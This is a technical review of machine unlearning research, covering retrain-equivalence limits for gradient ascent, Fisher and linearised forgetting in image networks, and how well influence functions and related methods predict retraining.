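Developers usually train language models in stages, each on different data and starting from the weights the previous stage produced. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of the stages can affect the result of deletion. The paper studies "local" methods, which use only gradients on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent.

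The linear model fits each stage's data with a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights. In an example with one weight that starts at 0, stage A has the outcome 1 and stage B has the outcome 3. The penalty counts as much as the fit, so each stage moves the weight halfway to its outcome. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.5 and then 1.75. Training on B and then A moves it to 1.5 and then 1.25. Retraining after deleting stage B gives 0.5 in both cases.

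Gradient ascent on B's squared error pushes the weight away from 3. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 1.2.

| Ascent steps | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.63 | 1.04 |

Each model passes close to 0.5, but one does so after about two steps and the other after about four, so no single number of steps works for both.

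Yu and colleagues prove this for any number of weights. If Δ₀ is the difference between two models before deletion, then after t steps it is

Δ_t = (I + M_U)ᵗΔ₀, where M_U = (2η/k)X_UᵀX_U.

Here X_U contains the features of the k forgotten examples and η is the step size. The outcomes cancel because both models subtract the same outcomes. The difference between the models grows exponentially in the directions that the forgotten features span, and for randomly drawn data Δ₀ almost surely has a nonzero component in those directions. The two models' predictions on a large enough test set therefore move apart exponentially. If both models have the same retrained model as their target, at most one can stay close to it.

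Exponential growth occurs partly because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, but the underlying problem affects other methods too. A weight of 1.75 and a deleted outcome of 3 are also consistent with training on B first and then on a stage A whose outcome was 2. Retraining without B would then give 1, not 0.5. No rule that uses only the trained weight and the deleted data can distinguish these histories, just as no rule could recover the starting weight in the two-weight example.

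An owner who still has the retained data can avoid this problem. A Newton step on stage A's penalised loss gives 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use retained data or that prepare for deletion during training. With several retained stages, the result of retraining depends on their order, so the owner also needs to know that order.

Yu and colleagues then tested language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, which covered following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage could come first, second, third or last, but the other three always came in the same order, so retraining without the refusal data has the same target wherever that stage came. The table shows how far one pass of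 gradient ascent on the refusal data lowered the average log-probability of refusals.

| Position of refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

Deletion was slowest when the refusal stage came last, and in the largest Qwen model it even made refusals more likely. Across three deletion methods and five models, the last position was slowest in 13 of 15 combinations. (Yu and colleagues mention only one exception, but their results contain two.)

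The one-weight example suggests a possible reason. A model that has just trained on the forget set fits it better, so its loss gradient on that set is smaller. This can't be the whole explanation, because some models that gave refusals nearly the same probability before deletion still diverged afterwards.

The order also affected the models' other abilities. After gradient ascent, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 6 percentage points when the refusal stage came first and fell by 23 when it came third. Most of these results come from single training runs. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds only for the smallest Qwen model. There, the differences between orders were clear in the first few steps, but the uncertainty then grew. The experiments show that the four versions can't all match retraining, but they don't show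 how close any version comes, because Yu and colleagues didn't compare any of the models with a retrained one.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model a refusal and two phrasings of a compliant answer to each of 40 unsafe requests. They then used gradient ascent to delete one of the compliant phrasings. In four of the six training orders, only that phrasing became less likely, and the model could still comply using the other one. In the remaining two orders, where the deleted phrasing was taught first, both phrasings became less likely than the refusal.

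## Experiments that applied the result to logistic regression and image networks

Golatkar and colleagues tested the complete scrubbing formula only on logistic regression. For image networks they omitted the step proved optimal in Proposition 3 and used only noise, which made the networks noticeably less accurate. In 2020 they included a step again, calculated with the formula for linearised networks, and the results improved.

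### Logistic regression

In the logistic regression test, one class consisted of two clusters of points, and the task was to delete one of them. Golatkar and colleagues trained the model with 100 random seeds, which let them estimate the distribution of the weights directly and compare scrubbing with retraining. The test broke two of the theorem's assumptions, because logistic loss is not quadratic and training used random batches of 10 points instead of gradient flow. Training also stopped after 10 passes, before converging, so the researchers used the time-dependent formula and added noise.

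After scrubbing, the two distributions overlapped almost perfectly, with a divergence below 1 nat. At the conference version's 0.72 nats, an attacker who starts from even odds could still be right up to 80% of the time. This limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, which uses the divergence between two distributions to bound how well anyone can tell them apart. The close overlap suggests that the code used the correct sign for the formula's third term, although the paper prints the wrong one.

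Logistic regression is a favourable case because the loss is convex and the model has few weights, so the Hessian is easy to compute exactly. An image network has a non-convex loss and many more weights.

### What changed for deep networks

A network's Hessian is too large to compute and may have negative eigenvalues. Golatkar and colleagues replaced it with the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[ ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ ],

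where x is a retained image and y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. F needs only first derivatives and never has negative eigenvalues. For logistic regression it equals the Hessian. In the earlier coin model, for instance, a predicted probability of 0.75 gives 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 per toss by either definition.

For a network with a million weights, F still has a trillion entries, so they kept only its diagonal, one number per weight. They found this too crude for a Newton step. Suppose two weights each have curvature 1, the off-diagonal entry is 0.9, and the trained weights are (1, 1) away from the minimum of the loss on the retained data. The gradient is then (1.9, 1.9), and a step that uses only the diagonal overshoots by 0.9 in each weight. If the weights are (1, −1) away instead, the gradient is (0.1, −0.1), and the step covers a tenth of the distance.

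The diagonal is more useful for choosing noise. If each weight receives independent noise, the expected rise in a quadratic loss is ½ tr(BΣ), which depends only on the diagonal of B. They therefore dropped the Newton step, set h(w) = w, and kept the noise:

S(w) = w + (λσ_h²)^(1/4) F^(−1/4) n,

where n is a standard normal vector. They call this Fisher forgetting. The noise must now hide the whole distance between the trained and retrained weights. In the four-number example, skipping the step raised the noise variance needed from 0.1 to 40. Fisher forgetting therefore relies on the shared pre-training to keep the two sets of weights close.

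They also changed the exponent. The theory gives F^(−1/4) when errors are equally large in every direction, but they report that F^(−1/2) worked better. If one weight has a Fisher information of 1 and another has 0.0001, F^(−1/4) gives the second weight 10 times as much noise as the first, and F^(−1/2) gives it 100 times as much. The steeper exponent is optimal if errors are larger where the loss is flatter. That is plausible for networks, but the experiments did not measure how the size of the errors varied with direction.

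A second method, variational forgetting, does without the Fisher matrix. It looks for noise that is as large as possible in all directions without raising the retained loss much, by minimising

E[ L_Dr(w + n) ] − λ log |Σ|,

where Σ is the covariance of the noise n. For a quadratic loss the first term rises by ½ tr(BΣ), and setting the derivative to zero gives Σ = 2λB⁻¹. This is the same shape of noise as Fisher forgetting with the exponent −1/2. In a network, the variational method has the advantage of measuring the loss at some distance from the trained weights instead of relying on gradients at one point.

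Both methods set the noise using only the retained data, and removing 100 images from tens of thousands hardly changes F. An owner would therefore add nearly the same noise whichever 100 images someone asked to delete. Deleting a whole class changes the noise more, because weights that matter mainly for that class have little effect on the remaining classes and so receive a lot of noise. Golatkar and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on handwritten digits, where scrubbing destroyed filters that had specialised in the digit 5.

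### Deleting 100 images

The main tests trained All-CNN, a small convolutional network, on two image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and ships. Lacuna-10, which Golatkar and colleagues assembled, contains at least 500 photographs of each of ten celebrities. For each dataset, they pre-trained the network on 100 other classes of the same kind, fine-tuned it on the ten classes, and then deleted 100 images from one class. The table gives averages over three seeds, except that each information bound is calculated by comparing runs with the same seed, without averaging within the bound.

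| Measure | Original | Retrained | Fisher | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: test error (%) | 14.4 | 14.6 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10: forget-set error (%) | 0.0 | 19.3 | 23.3 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10: retained error (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10: information bound (thousand nats) | – | – | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| Lacuna-10: test error (%) | 10.2 | 10.3 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Lacuna-10: forget-set error (%) | 0.0 | 15.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
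| Lacuna-10: retained error (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Lacuna-10: information bound (thousand nats) | – | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |

On CIFAR-10, Fisher forgetting raised the forget-set error to 23.3%, close to the retrained network's 19.3%. Fine-tuning on the retained images, reversing the gradient on the forget set and retraining with random labels all left this error at 0%. But the noise also caused mistakes on 8% of the retained images, all of which the retrained network classified correctly, and raised the test error by about 5 percentage points. The table has no separate figure for retained images of the same class, so it is hard to tell how much the noise affected the deleted images in particular.

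The match with retraining was worse in other experiments. On Lacuna-10, the Fisher network's forget-set error was 8.0%, about half that of the retrained network, and with a larger network, ResNet-18, the error was 17.7% after Fisher forgetting and 29.0% after retraining. Variational forgetting did about as much damage as Fisher forgetting on CIFAR-10 but raised the forget-set error to only 6.3%. The two methods would use the same shape of noise if the loss were quadratic, so the gap between them probably comes from the approximations.

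Deleting a whole class worked better. The Fisher network misclassified all the deleted CIFAR-10 images, as would any network that had never seen the class. Its test error was 23.7%, compared with 21.1% after retraining, and its error on the retained images was 2.6%. However, simply reversing the gradient on the deleted class also produced 100% error on that class, without increasing the error on the retained images.

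The information bounds are far too large to guarantee privacy. They cannot rule out a membership attack, in which someone tries to determine whether an image was in the training set. The answer to that yes-or-no question contains at most 0.69 nats of information, but the bound is nearly 5,000 times that for Lacuna-10 and nearly 50,000 times that for CIFAR-10. Deleting a whole CIFAR-10 class gave a bound of 458,000 nats.

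An attacker might not be able to extract this much information, because the bound also counts differences in the weights that don't affect the network's behaviour. Spread over 100 images, 33,400 nats is about 60 bytes per image, whereas an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 bytes. An attacker therefore could not expect to recover exact copies of all 100 images, but 60 bytes per image would be more than enough to reveal that each was in the training data.

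The bound compares the scrubbed network with a noisy retrained one, whereas the table compares error rates with those of the retrained network without noise, which is the model an owner would want.

### Relearning and the loss between two models

A network that still holds information about deleted images should relearn them quickly. Golatkar and colleagues trained each scrubbed network on the full dataset again and recorded the first pass at which its loss fell below a threshold. They plotted these times but gave no numbers in the text. Networks scrubbed by fine-tuning, reversed gradients or random labels relearned quickly, even when their error on the deleted images had looked right. Networks scrubbed by the Fisher and variational methods took longer, closer to the time a retrained network needed.

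Slow relearning does not by itself show that a network has forgotten the data, because a network with noisy weights may be slow to learn anything. Measuring how long the network took to recover its accuracy on the retained images would have helped distinguish forgetting from general damage.

The test does expose methods that only change the output, and so does the network's confidence. Training with random labels left the network almost completely unsure about the deleted images. A network retrained without those images was not this unsure, so an attacker could identify them by the unusual uncertainty. After Fisher or variational forgetting, confidence on the deleted images was closer to that of the retrained network.

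To justify applying a quadratic method to a network, Golatkar and colleagues plotted the retained loss along the straight line from the original weights to the retrained ones, and somewhat beyond both. The curve was convex and almost flat. The lack of a barrier between the two networks along this line supports the assumption that they are close.

But a network has as many independent directions as weights, and a plot along a line tests only one of them. The function x² − y² curves upward along the x-axis and downward along the y-axis, so a plot along the x-axis would not show the downward curvature. The Newton step uses the curvature in every direction. Drawing this line also required retraining the network first. A nearly flat loss makes the retrained weights harder to find, because dividing by a small curvature magnifies errors.

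### The linearised-network tests

In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, the same researchers moved the weights before adding noise. They used the linearised-network formula, which requires a large kernel matrix, so they were limited to much smaller datasets. Each had 500 training images, 100 from each of five classes, and the task was to delete 25 images from one class. They again used All-CNN and ResNet-18, pre-trained on other images and then fine-tuned until they made no training errors.

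Fine-tuning included the penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights. Its strength was 0.1, 200 times that of the ordinary weight decay in the earlier experiments, and this helped keep the weights where a linear approximation is most accurate. Any success therefore applies only to networks trained this way and to data from the fine-tuning stage.

Golatkar and colleagues report that the new method matched the retrained networks on errors, relearning time and a simple membership attack, within the variation between runs. Fisher forgetting, which they ran on the same networks, reached a similar level of forgetting only with much higher errors on retained and test images, because it did not first move the weights closer to those of the retrained networks.

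They also compared the network's output probabilities with those of the retrained network along the path of the step. The difference on the deleted images fell steadily and was smallest at the end, while the difference on the retained images was small from the start and barely changed. This is better evidence than the error rate alone, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes with different probabilities. It also shows that the step went in the right direction, so the sign error in the printed formula evidently did not affect the experiments.

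A new bound covered attackers who can query the network but cannot see its weights. Near the scrubbed weights, Gaussian noise in the weights produces roughly Gaussian noise in the outputs, so the divergence between two sets of outputs has a simple formula. For one query to a five-class network, the formula compares five numbers instead of every weight. The bound was orders of magnitude smaller than the bound for the weights at the same accuracy. But it grows with the number of queries, and querying the deleted images revealed more than querying other images did.

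The formula did not produce these results unaided. Its first problem was that the step came out too short. The linearised model predicts where training on the full set ends and where retraining ends, but real training moved the weights farther from their starting point than predicted. Golatkar and colleagues kept the direction between the two predicted endpoints and lengthened the step, as though the predicted and real endpoints were the corners of an isosceles trapezium:

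real gap = predicted gap + 2 sin α × shortfall.

The shortfall is the distance between the predicted and actual weights after full training, which the owner can calculate. α describes how quickly the sides of the trapezium spread apart. If the predicted gap is 1, the shortfall is 2 and sin α is 0.1, the step grows from 1 to 1.4. The construction assumes that the prediction for the retrained weights would fall short by the same amount, which the owner could confirm only by retraining the network.

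The networks were trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For this loss, the theory uses the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the network's outputs. Another correction replaced this matrix with the identity, which in effect treats the loss as squared error, and this worked better. The researchers suggest that the original matrix gives the wrong curvature when the network's predictions are very confident.

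The third choice was where to linearise the network. The derivation uses output gradients at the pre-trained weights, but gradients at the trained weights gave a better direction. The two sets of gradients would be the same in a linear model, so the improvement suggests that the network was not quite linear even over this short distance, despite the strong penalty. None of these adjustments is unreasonable, but the formula that worked on small datasets was a tuned version, and the theorem does not predict how well a tuned version will work elsewhere.

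### Independent tests of both methods

In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues repeated the 2020 set-up using the public code for both methods. The table shows the results of deleting 25 of 500 images, as percentages. Retraining gave an error of at most 0.1% on the retained images.

| Images and network | Forget-set error: retrained | Forget-set error: Fisher | Forget-set error: linearised | Retained error: Fisher | Retained error: linearised |
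|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, ResNet-18 | 28.8 | 4.8 | 22.4 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR, All-CNN | 28.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Faces, All-CNN | 4.7 | 39.3 | 3.3 | 51.1 | 0.0 |

The linearised method again did little or no harm to accuracy on the retained images. On CIFAR, its results with ResNet-18 were fairly close to those of retraining, but with All-CNN it raised the forget-set error only about half as much as retraining did. The face tests are less informative, since an error of 4.8% on 25 images is about one misclassified image. Fisher forgetting did badly on nearly every measure, and with All-CNN it ruined the face classifier.

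Kurmanji and colleagues conclude that the linearised method forgets poorly, but these particular tests rewarded the highest possible error on the forget set. That is a sensible goal for removing a harmful bias, but it differs from matching a retrained model. By the retraining standard, the linearised method had the closest forget-set error of all the methods they tried in two of the four cases. Their own method, SCRUB, overshot in all four. (SCRUB trains the network further, pushing its predictions away from the original ones on the forget set and keeping them close on the retained set.)

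In a harder test, Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 50 images in each of two CIFAR classes, trained a network on the result, and tried to remove the influence of the 100 mislabelled images. With ResNet-18, the original network confused the two classes on an average of 92 of 200 test images, and a retrained one on about 18. Fisher forgetting reduced the number to 79, the linearised method to 52, and SCRUB to about 20. With All-CNN, the linearised method reduced the number from about 81 to 54, while retraining gave 11.

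The error here was on new images, so it shows how much influence remained on the network's general behaviour. The linearised method removed only 54% of the excess confusion with one network and 38% with the other. The forget set made up a fifth of the training data, and wrong labels can change the weights a lot, so the linear approximation had to cover a larger change in the weights. Kurmanji and colleagues suspect that methods of this kind fail because the original and retrained weights are not close enough.

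Fisher forgetting did better in tests that deleted a whole class from a larger dataset. After it removed one of the ten celebrities a ResNet-18 had been trained on, the network misclassified all the deleted photographs and none of the retained ones. Its test error was 3.3%, compared with 2.9% for retraining. On CIFAR-10, however, the test error was 26.4%, compared with 14.7% for retraining.

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, found much greater damage. After they used Fisher forgetting to delete 100 random CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18, its accuracy on the retained images was 12.7%, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Retraining gave 91.5%. When they deleted the rocket class from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, retained accuracy fell to 1.2%, also close to chance.

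A collapse this complete may mean that the noise was too strong for these networks. Foster and colleagues searched for good settings for their own method, which shrinks only the weights that are unusually important to the forget set, but they describe no such search for Fisher forgetting. Weaker noise would have preserved more accuracy but hidden less information about the forget set. The result shows that the noise strength needs careful tuning, and an owner who wants to tune it to match retraining needs a retrained network for comparison.

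Fisher forgetting was also slower than retraining, which removes the main reason to use it. It took 6 to 14 times as long in tests by Kurmanji and colleagues. In tests by Foster and colleagues, deleting the 100 CIFAR-10 images took 3,225 seconds, against 308 for retraining, and deleting the rocket class took about eight hours, against half an hour. Fisher forgetting took roughly 290 to 320 seconds per class in the dataset across their four tests. This pattern would be expected if the code computes a separate gradient for every possible label of every image, as the definition of F suggests. Drawing one label at random for each image would be faster but noisier.

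Recent comparisons tend to test newer methods. One class-deletion comparison in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) tests nine methods, but not Fisher forgetting or the linearised method. The newer methods have not solved the problem either. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that several methods, including SCRUB and the one by Foster and colleagues, leave networks too accurate on randomly deleted images. Another of these methods, influence unlearning, moves the weights using an influence function, so it is closer to the Newton step than Fisher forgetting is.

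### Repeated scrubbing in reinforcement learning

Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, also used the optimal formula, but for reinforcement learning rather than deletion requests. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, and it may rely too heavily on what it learned at the start, when it acted almost at random. Falzari and Sabatelli tried to weaken this early influence by scrubbing the agent's networks repeatedly during training, with the current batch of experience as the retained set and everything earlier as the forget set.

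The researchers start from the noisy Newton step and change it in much the same way as the 2019 network experiments did. They replace the Hessian with an approximate Fisher matrix, F, and drop the step itself, leaving only noise proportional to F^(−1/4). They argue that ordinary training already moves the weights in a similar direction, and that a full Newton step every few updates would disrupt learning. Their approximation of F is better than a diagonal one because it keeps some of the relations between weights, and it added 10–20% to the training time.

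The agents learned ten simulated control tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, with five random seeds each. Scrubbing raised the average final reward on only five of the tasks, including the four-legged robot (from 583 to 873) and a humanoid (from 69 to 137). The reward fell from 267 to 148 on a one-legged hopper and from 145 to about 6 on a two-link pendulum. The paper's text gives different averages, such as 95 and 150 for the humanoid.

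Plain Gaussian noise also helped on the two tasks with the largest gains. Fisher noise did only modestly better on those tasks, though it gave steadier learning. Falzari and Sabatelli set the size of the plain noise from the average weight instead of matching it to the Fisher noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the Fisher matrix. They also didn't train an agent without the early experience for comparison. Higher rewards show that noise can help an agent keep learning, but they don't measure how much of the early experience remains in its weights.

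## Measurements of how well the quadratic step predicts retraining in deep networks

Much of the evidence on how well the quadratic step works in deep networks comes from research on influence functions, which estimate how removing a training example would change a model. Researchers check these estimates by retraining without the examples. The estimates closely match the results of retraining in small, regularised networks, but in larger ones they are often almost unrelated to those results.

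### How the tests work

The influence function moves the trained weights to w + A⁻¹∇L_Df(w). This is the Newton step written with the forget-set gradient, but with the full Hessian A in place of B. Both formulas assume that the curvature is constant between the trained and retrained weights. Using A instead of B may cause some of the error in these tests, especially in models with many weights per example.

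Most tests compare losses, not weights. Multiplying the predicted change in the weights by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the predicted change in that loss:

∇ℓ_test(w)ᵀ A⁻¹ ∇L_Df(w).

Researchers calculate the predicted change for many training examples, then remove each one, retrain and record the actual change. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and actual changes follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation compares only their rankings.

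Neither correlation measures whether the predictions are the right size. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence function predicts that deleting each in turn would change the trained weight by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and −1.5. The actual changes are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and −2. Both correlations are exactly 1, although each prediction is only three quarters of the actual change.

### Early tests on image classifiers

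In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first tested an iris classifier small enough to compute the exact Hessian. With weight decay, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The deeper networks had a more sharply curved loss, and the influence function was worse at predicting how far their weights would move.

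The quadratic step generally predicted retraining less well in larger networks. On handwritten digits, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 weights, 0.83 for one with 44,000 and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.81 for the 44,000-weight design and 0.46 for ResNet-50. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest predicted influence. In the smallest network, the correlation was much lower for training images of below-average influence, which matters for deletion because the owner cannot choose whose data to remove.

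Basu and colleagues also ran the test on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, and found correlations below 0.15 for both of their test images. But the test may have had little chance of finding a high correlation, because training for two more passes on the full dataset changed the loss on one of the test images by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

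To save time, they retrained from the trained weights instead of from scratch, and found that both kinds of retraining gave similar correlations. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) disputes the method, concluding that the retraining procedure used to validate influence functions is not valid for most applications of deep learning. The choice of starting weights is especially important for scrubbing, because its standard is a model that never trained on the forget set.

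### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, removed 20 random training examples from each model, one at a time. They divided the difference between the influence function's prediction and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting weights and continuing from the trained weights. In the earlier two-weight linear model, retraining ends at (1, 0.7), but continuing from (1, 1) changes nothing.
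- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts like a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
- The non-convergence gap arises when training stops early. Further training would then move the weights even if nobody deleted anything, and the influence function leaves this movement out.
- The linearisation error comes from treating the model's response to a deletion as a straight line.
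- The solver error comes from computing A⁻¹ times the gradient only approximately.

The table gives the size of each part, measured as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training data. Output scales differ between models, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
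| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

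The first three gaps account for most of the disagreement in every network. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. They call the quantity that influence functions do approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the weight vector v that minimises

(1/N) Σ D_i(f(v, x_i), f(w, x_i)) − (1/N) ℓ_removed(v) + ½λ‖v − w‖²,

where w is the trained weight vector, N is the number of training examples and λ is the damping. D_i is a Bregman divergence, which for squared error is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The PBRF therefore fits the removed example less well while keeping the model's other predictions, and its weights, close to what they were.

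The PBRF can be far from the result of retraining, as the early-stopped version of the four-number example shows. Training stopped at 2.528, and the owner deletes the 10. Without damping, the PBRF is 0.038, the same value that the Newton step using only the forget set gave. Retraining for the same time gives 1.055.

Across five networks trained on digits, the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and retraining from scratch ranged from −0.08 to 0.12. The correlation with retraining from the trained weights ranged from −0.51 to 0.58, and with the PBRF from 0.52 to 0.99. Each correlation was computed from only 20 deletions, so chance alone could easily produce a value of 0.2 or −0.2.

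The PBRF is useful for finding mislabeled data. When Bae and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in a set of digits, they could find more than 80% of the errors by inspecting the 20% of images that the PBRF ranked as most influential. It is less useful to an owner who must reproduce a retrained model.

The retraining from scratch lasted 50% longer than the original training, and this extra training explains much of the mismatch in those tests. In another experiment, Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and used the difference as the effect of deletion. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on digits and from 0.05 to 0.69 on clothing images. Because both continued runs began at the trained weights, the experiment does not measure the warm-start gap.

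### Better approximations of the curvature

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces a trillion entries of the Hessian with two matrices of a million entries each. The first describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the second describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. K-FAC ignores Hessian entries that link different layers and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients.

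K-FAC's independence assumption can give the wrong curvature even for one weight. Suppose there are two training examples, one with a squared input of 1 and a squared gradient of 0, and the other with these values reversed. The true curvature is the average of the products, which is 0, but K-FAC multiplies the averages and gets 0.25. A variant called EK-FAC corrects the error in this case by making another pass through the data to measure the curvature along each of K-FAC's eigenvectors. It doesn't change the eigenvectors, so it can't correct every error in a larger layer.

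In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether such errors affect predictions about retraining. They trained small networks to classify images of digits, removed random halves of the training set, and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. The exact Hessian generally predicted retraining best, followed in order by the Gauss–Newton matrix (which equals the Fisher matrix for the usual classification losses), the Gauss–Newton matrix without the terms that link different layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

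The most harmful approximation depended on the stage of training. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused 72% of the accuracy lost in going from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. After 1,000 passes it caused only 5%, while ignoring interactions between layers caused 47%. Predictions were worse in deeper networks even with the exact Hessian, so a better curvature estimate can't eliminate all of the error.

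*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that EK-FAC's extra pass improves influence estimates, but *Under the Influence* (2026) finds no clear improvement and uses plain K-FAC.

EK-FAC makes the calculation possible for very large models, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. But that paper's target is the PBRF rather than retraining, so the size of its models is not evidence that the formula predicts retraining at that scale.

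### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses the entire training run instead of the curvature at its end. It multiplies each example's loss by a factor that is normally 1, and computes the derivative of a chosen output of the final model with respect to each factor. Applying the chain rule backward through the training steps gives the exact derivatives for all examples at once. To predict the output after removing some examples, it subtracts their derivatives from the original output.

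If training on the four numbers stops when the weight is 2.528, this method predicts a weight of 1.212 after the 10 is deleted. The influence function predicts 0.660, and retraining gives 1.055. If training converges, both methods predict 2.5 instead of the correct 2, because both extrapolate linearly from a slight change in the 10's factor to its complete removal.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained with the same seed, and compared MAGIC's predicted losses on test examples with the actual losses. With 1% of the data removed, the average Spearman correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned by training small added matrices. Two other methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, reached only about 0.25 on the ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

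The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the older methods estimate the average effect over many seeds and the test used a single seed. Even so, it suggests that the effects of small deletions on a network can be predictable even when a formula based on the network's final curvature predicts them badly. A high score for MAGIC is therefore not evidence that the Newton step predicts retraining well.

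Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) changes the training procedure to achieve this. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred initial training steps can be enough to make the rest of training smooth if they treat the resulting weights as the starting point, but the predictions then ignore the data's effect during those initial steps. Computing the derivatives for each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) looks for a way to recover the derivatives for many test examples at once.

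### Random seeds

Using one seed removes a source of noise that can overwhelm the effect of a deletion. Suppose the effects of different deletions on a test loss have a standard deviation of 0.01, and changing the seed adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even a perfect prediction of each deletion's average effect would have a correlation of only 0.2 with the results of single runs. Averaging 25 retrained models for each deletion would raise this correlation to 0.71.

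*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) instead predicts how a deletion changes the whole distribution of trained models. In a simple regression task, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but greatly increased the variation between runs. A test based on averages would rate this example as unimportant, but a scrubbing procedure would still have to reproduce the increased variation to match the distribution of retrained models.

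Under certain assumptions, influence functions provably approximate differentiation through the training run when training is long enough, even if the loss is not convex. This helps explain why influence functions sometimes work in deep networks, but real training may be too short for the approximation to be good.

### Predicting an output does not give the weights

Every correlation reported here for networks larger than the iris classifier is for losses on test examples. Scrubbing has to produce a complete set of weights, and many weight changes have the same effect on one test loss, so predicting that loss correctly doesn't identify the right change. An attacker would also be more likely to query the deleted examples than ordinary test examples.

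Differentiating forward through training does give a prediction for the weights. Mlodozeniec and colleagues update the response r, which is the derivative of the weights with respect to the strength of the deletion, at each training step. In simplified form, the rule is

r_(t+1) = (I − ηH_t) r_t + ηg_t,

where η is the learning rate, H_t is the Hessian for the current batch and g_t is the gradient from any forgotten examples in it. At the end, w + r estimates the retrained weights. In the four-number example this again gives 1.212.

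This calculation is impractical for deletion because it would normally take longer than retraining. For each new forget set, the owner must go through the entire training run again and multiply the Hessian by a vector at each step.

### Second-order deletion in language models

Methods that use curvature to delete data from large networks must approximate the Hessian or change only some of the weights. Mehta, Pal and colleagues took the second approach in 2022, using a statistical test to choose the weights most relevant to the deleted example.

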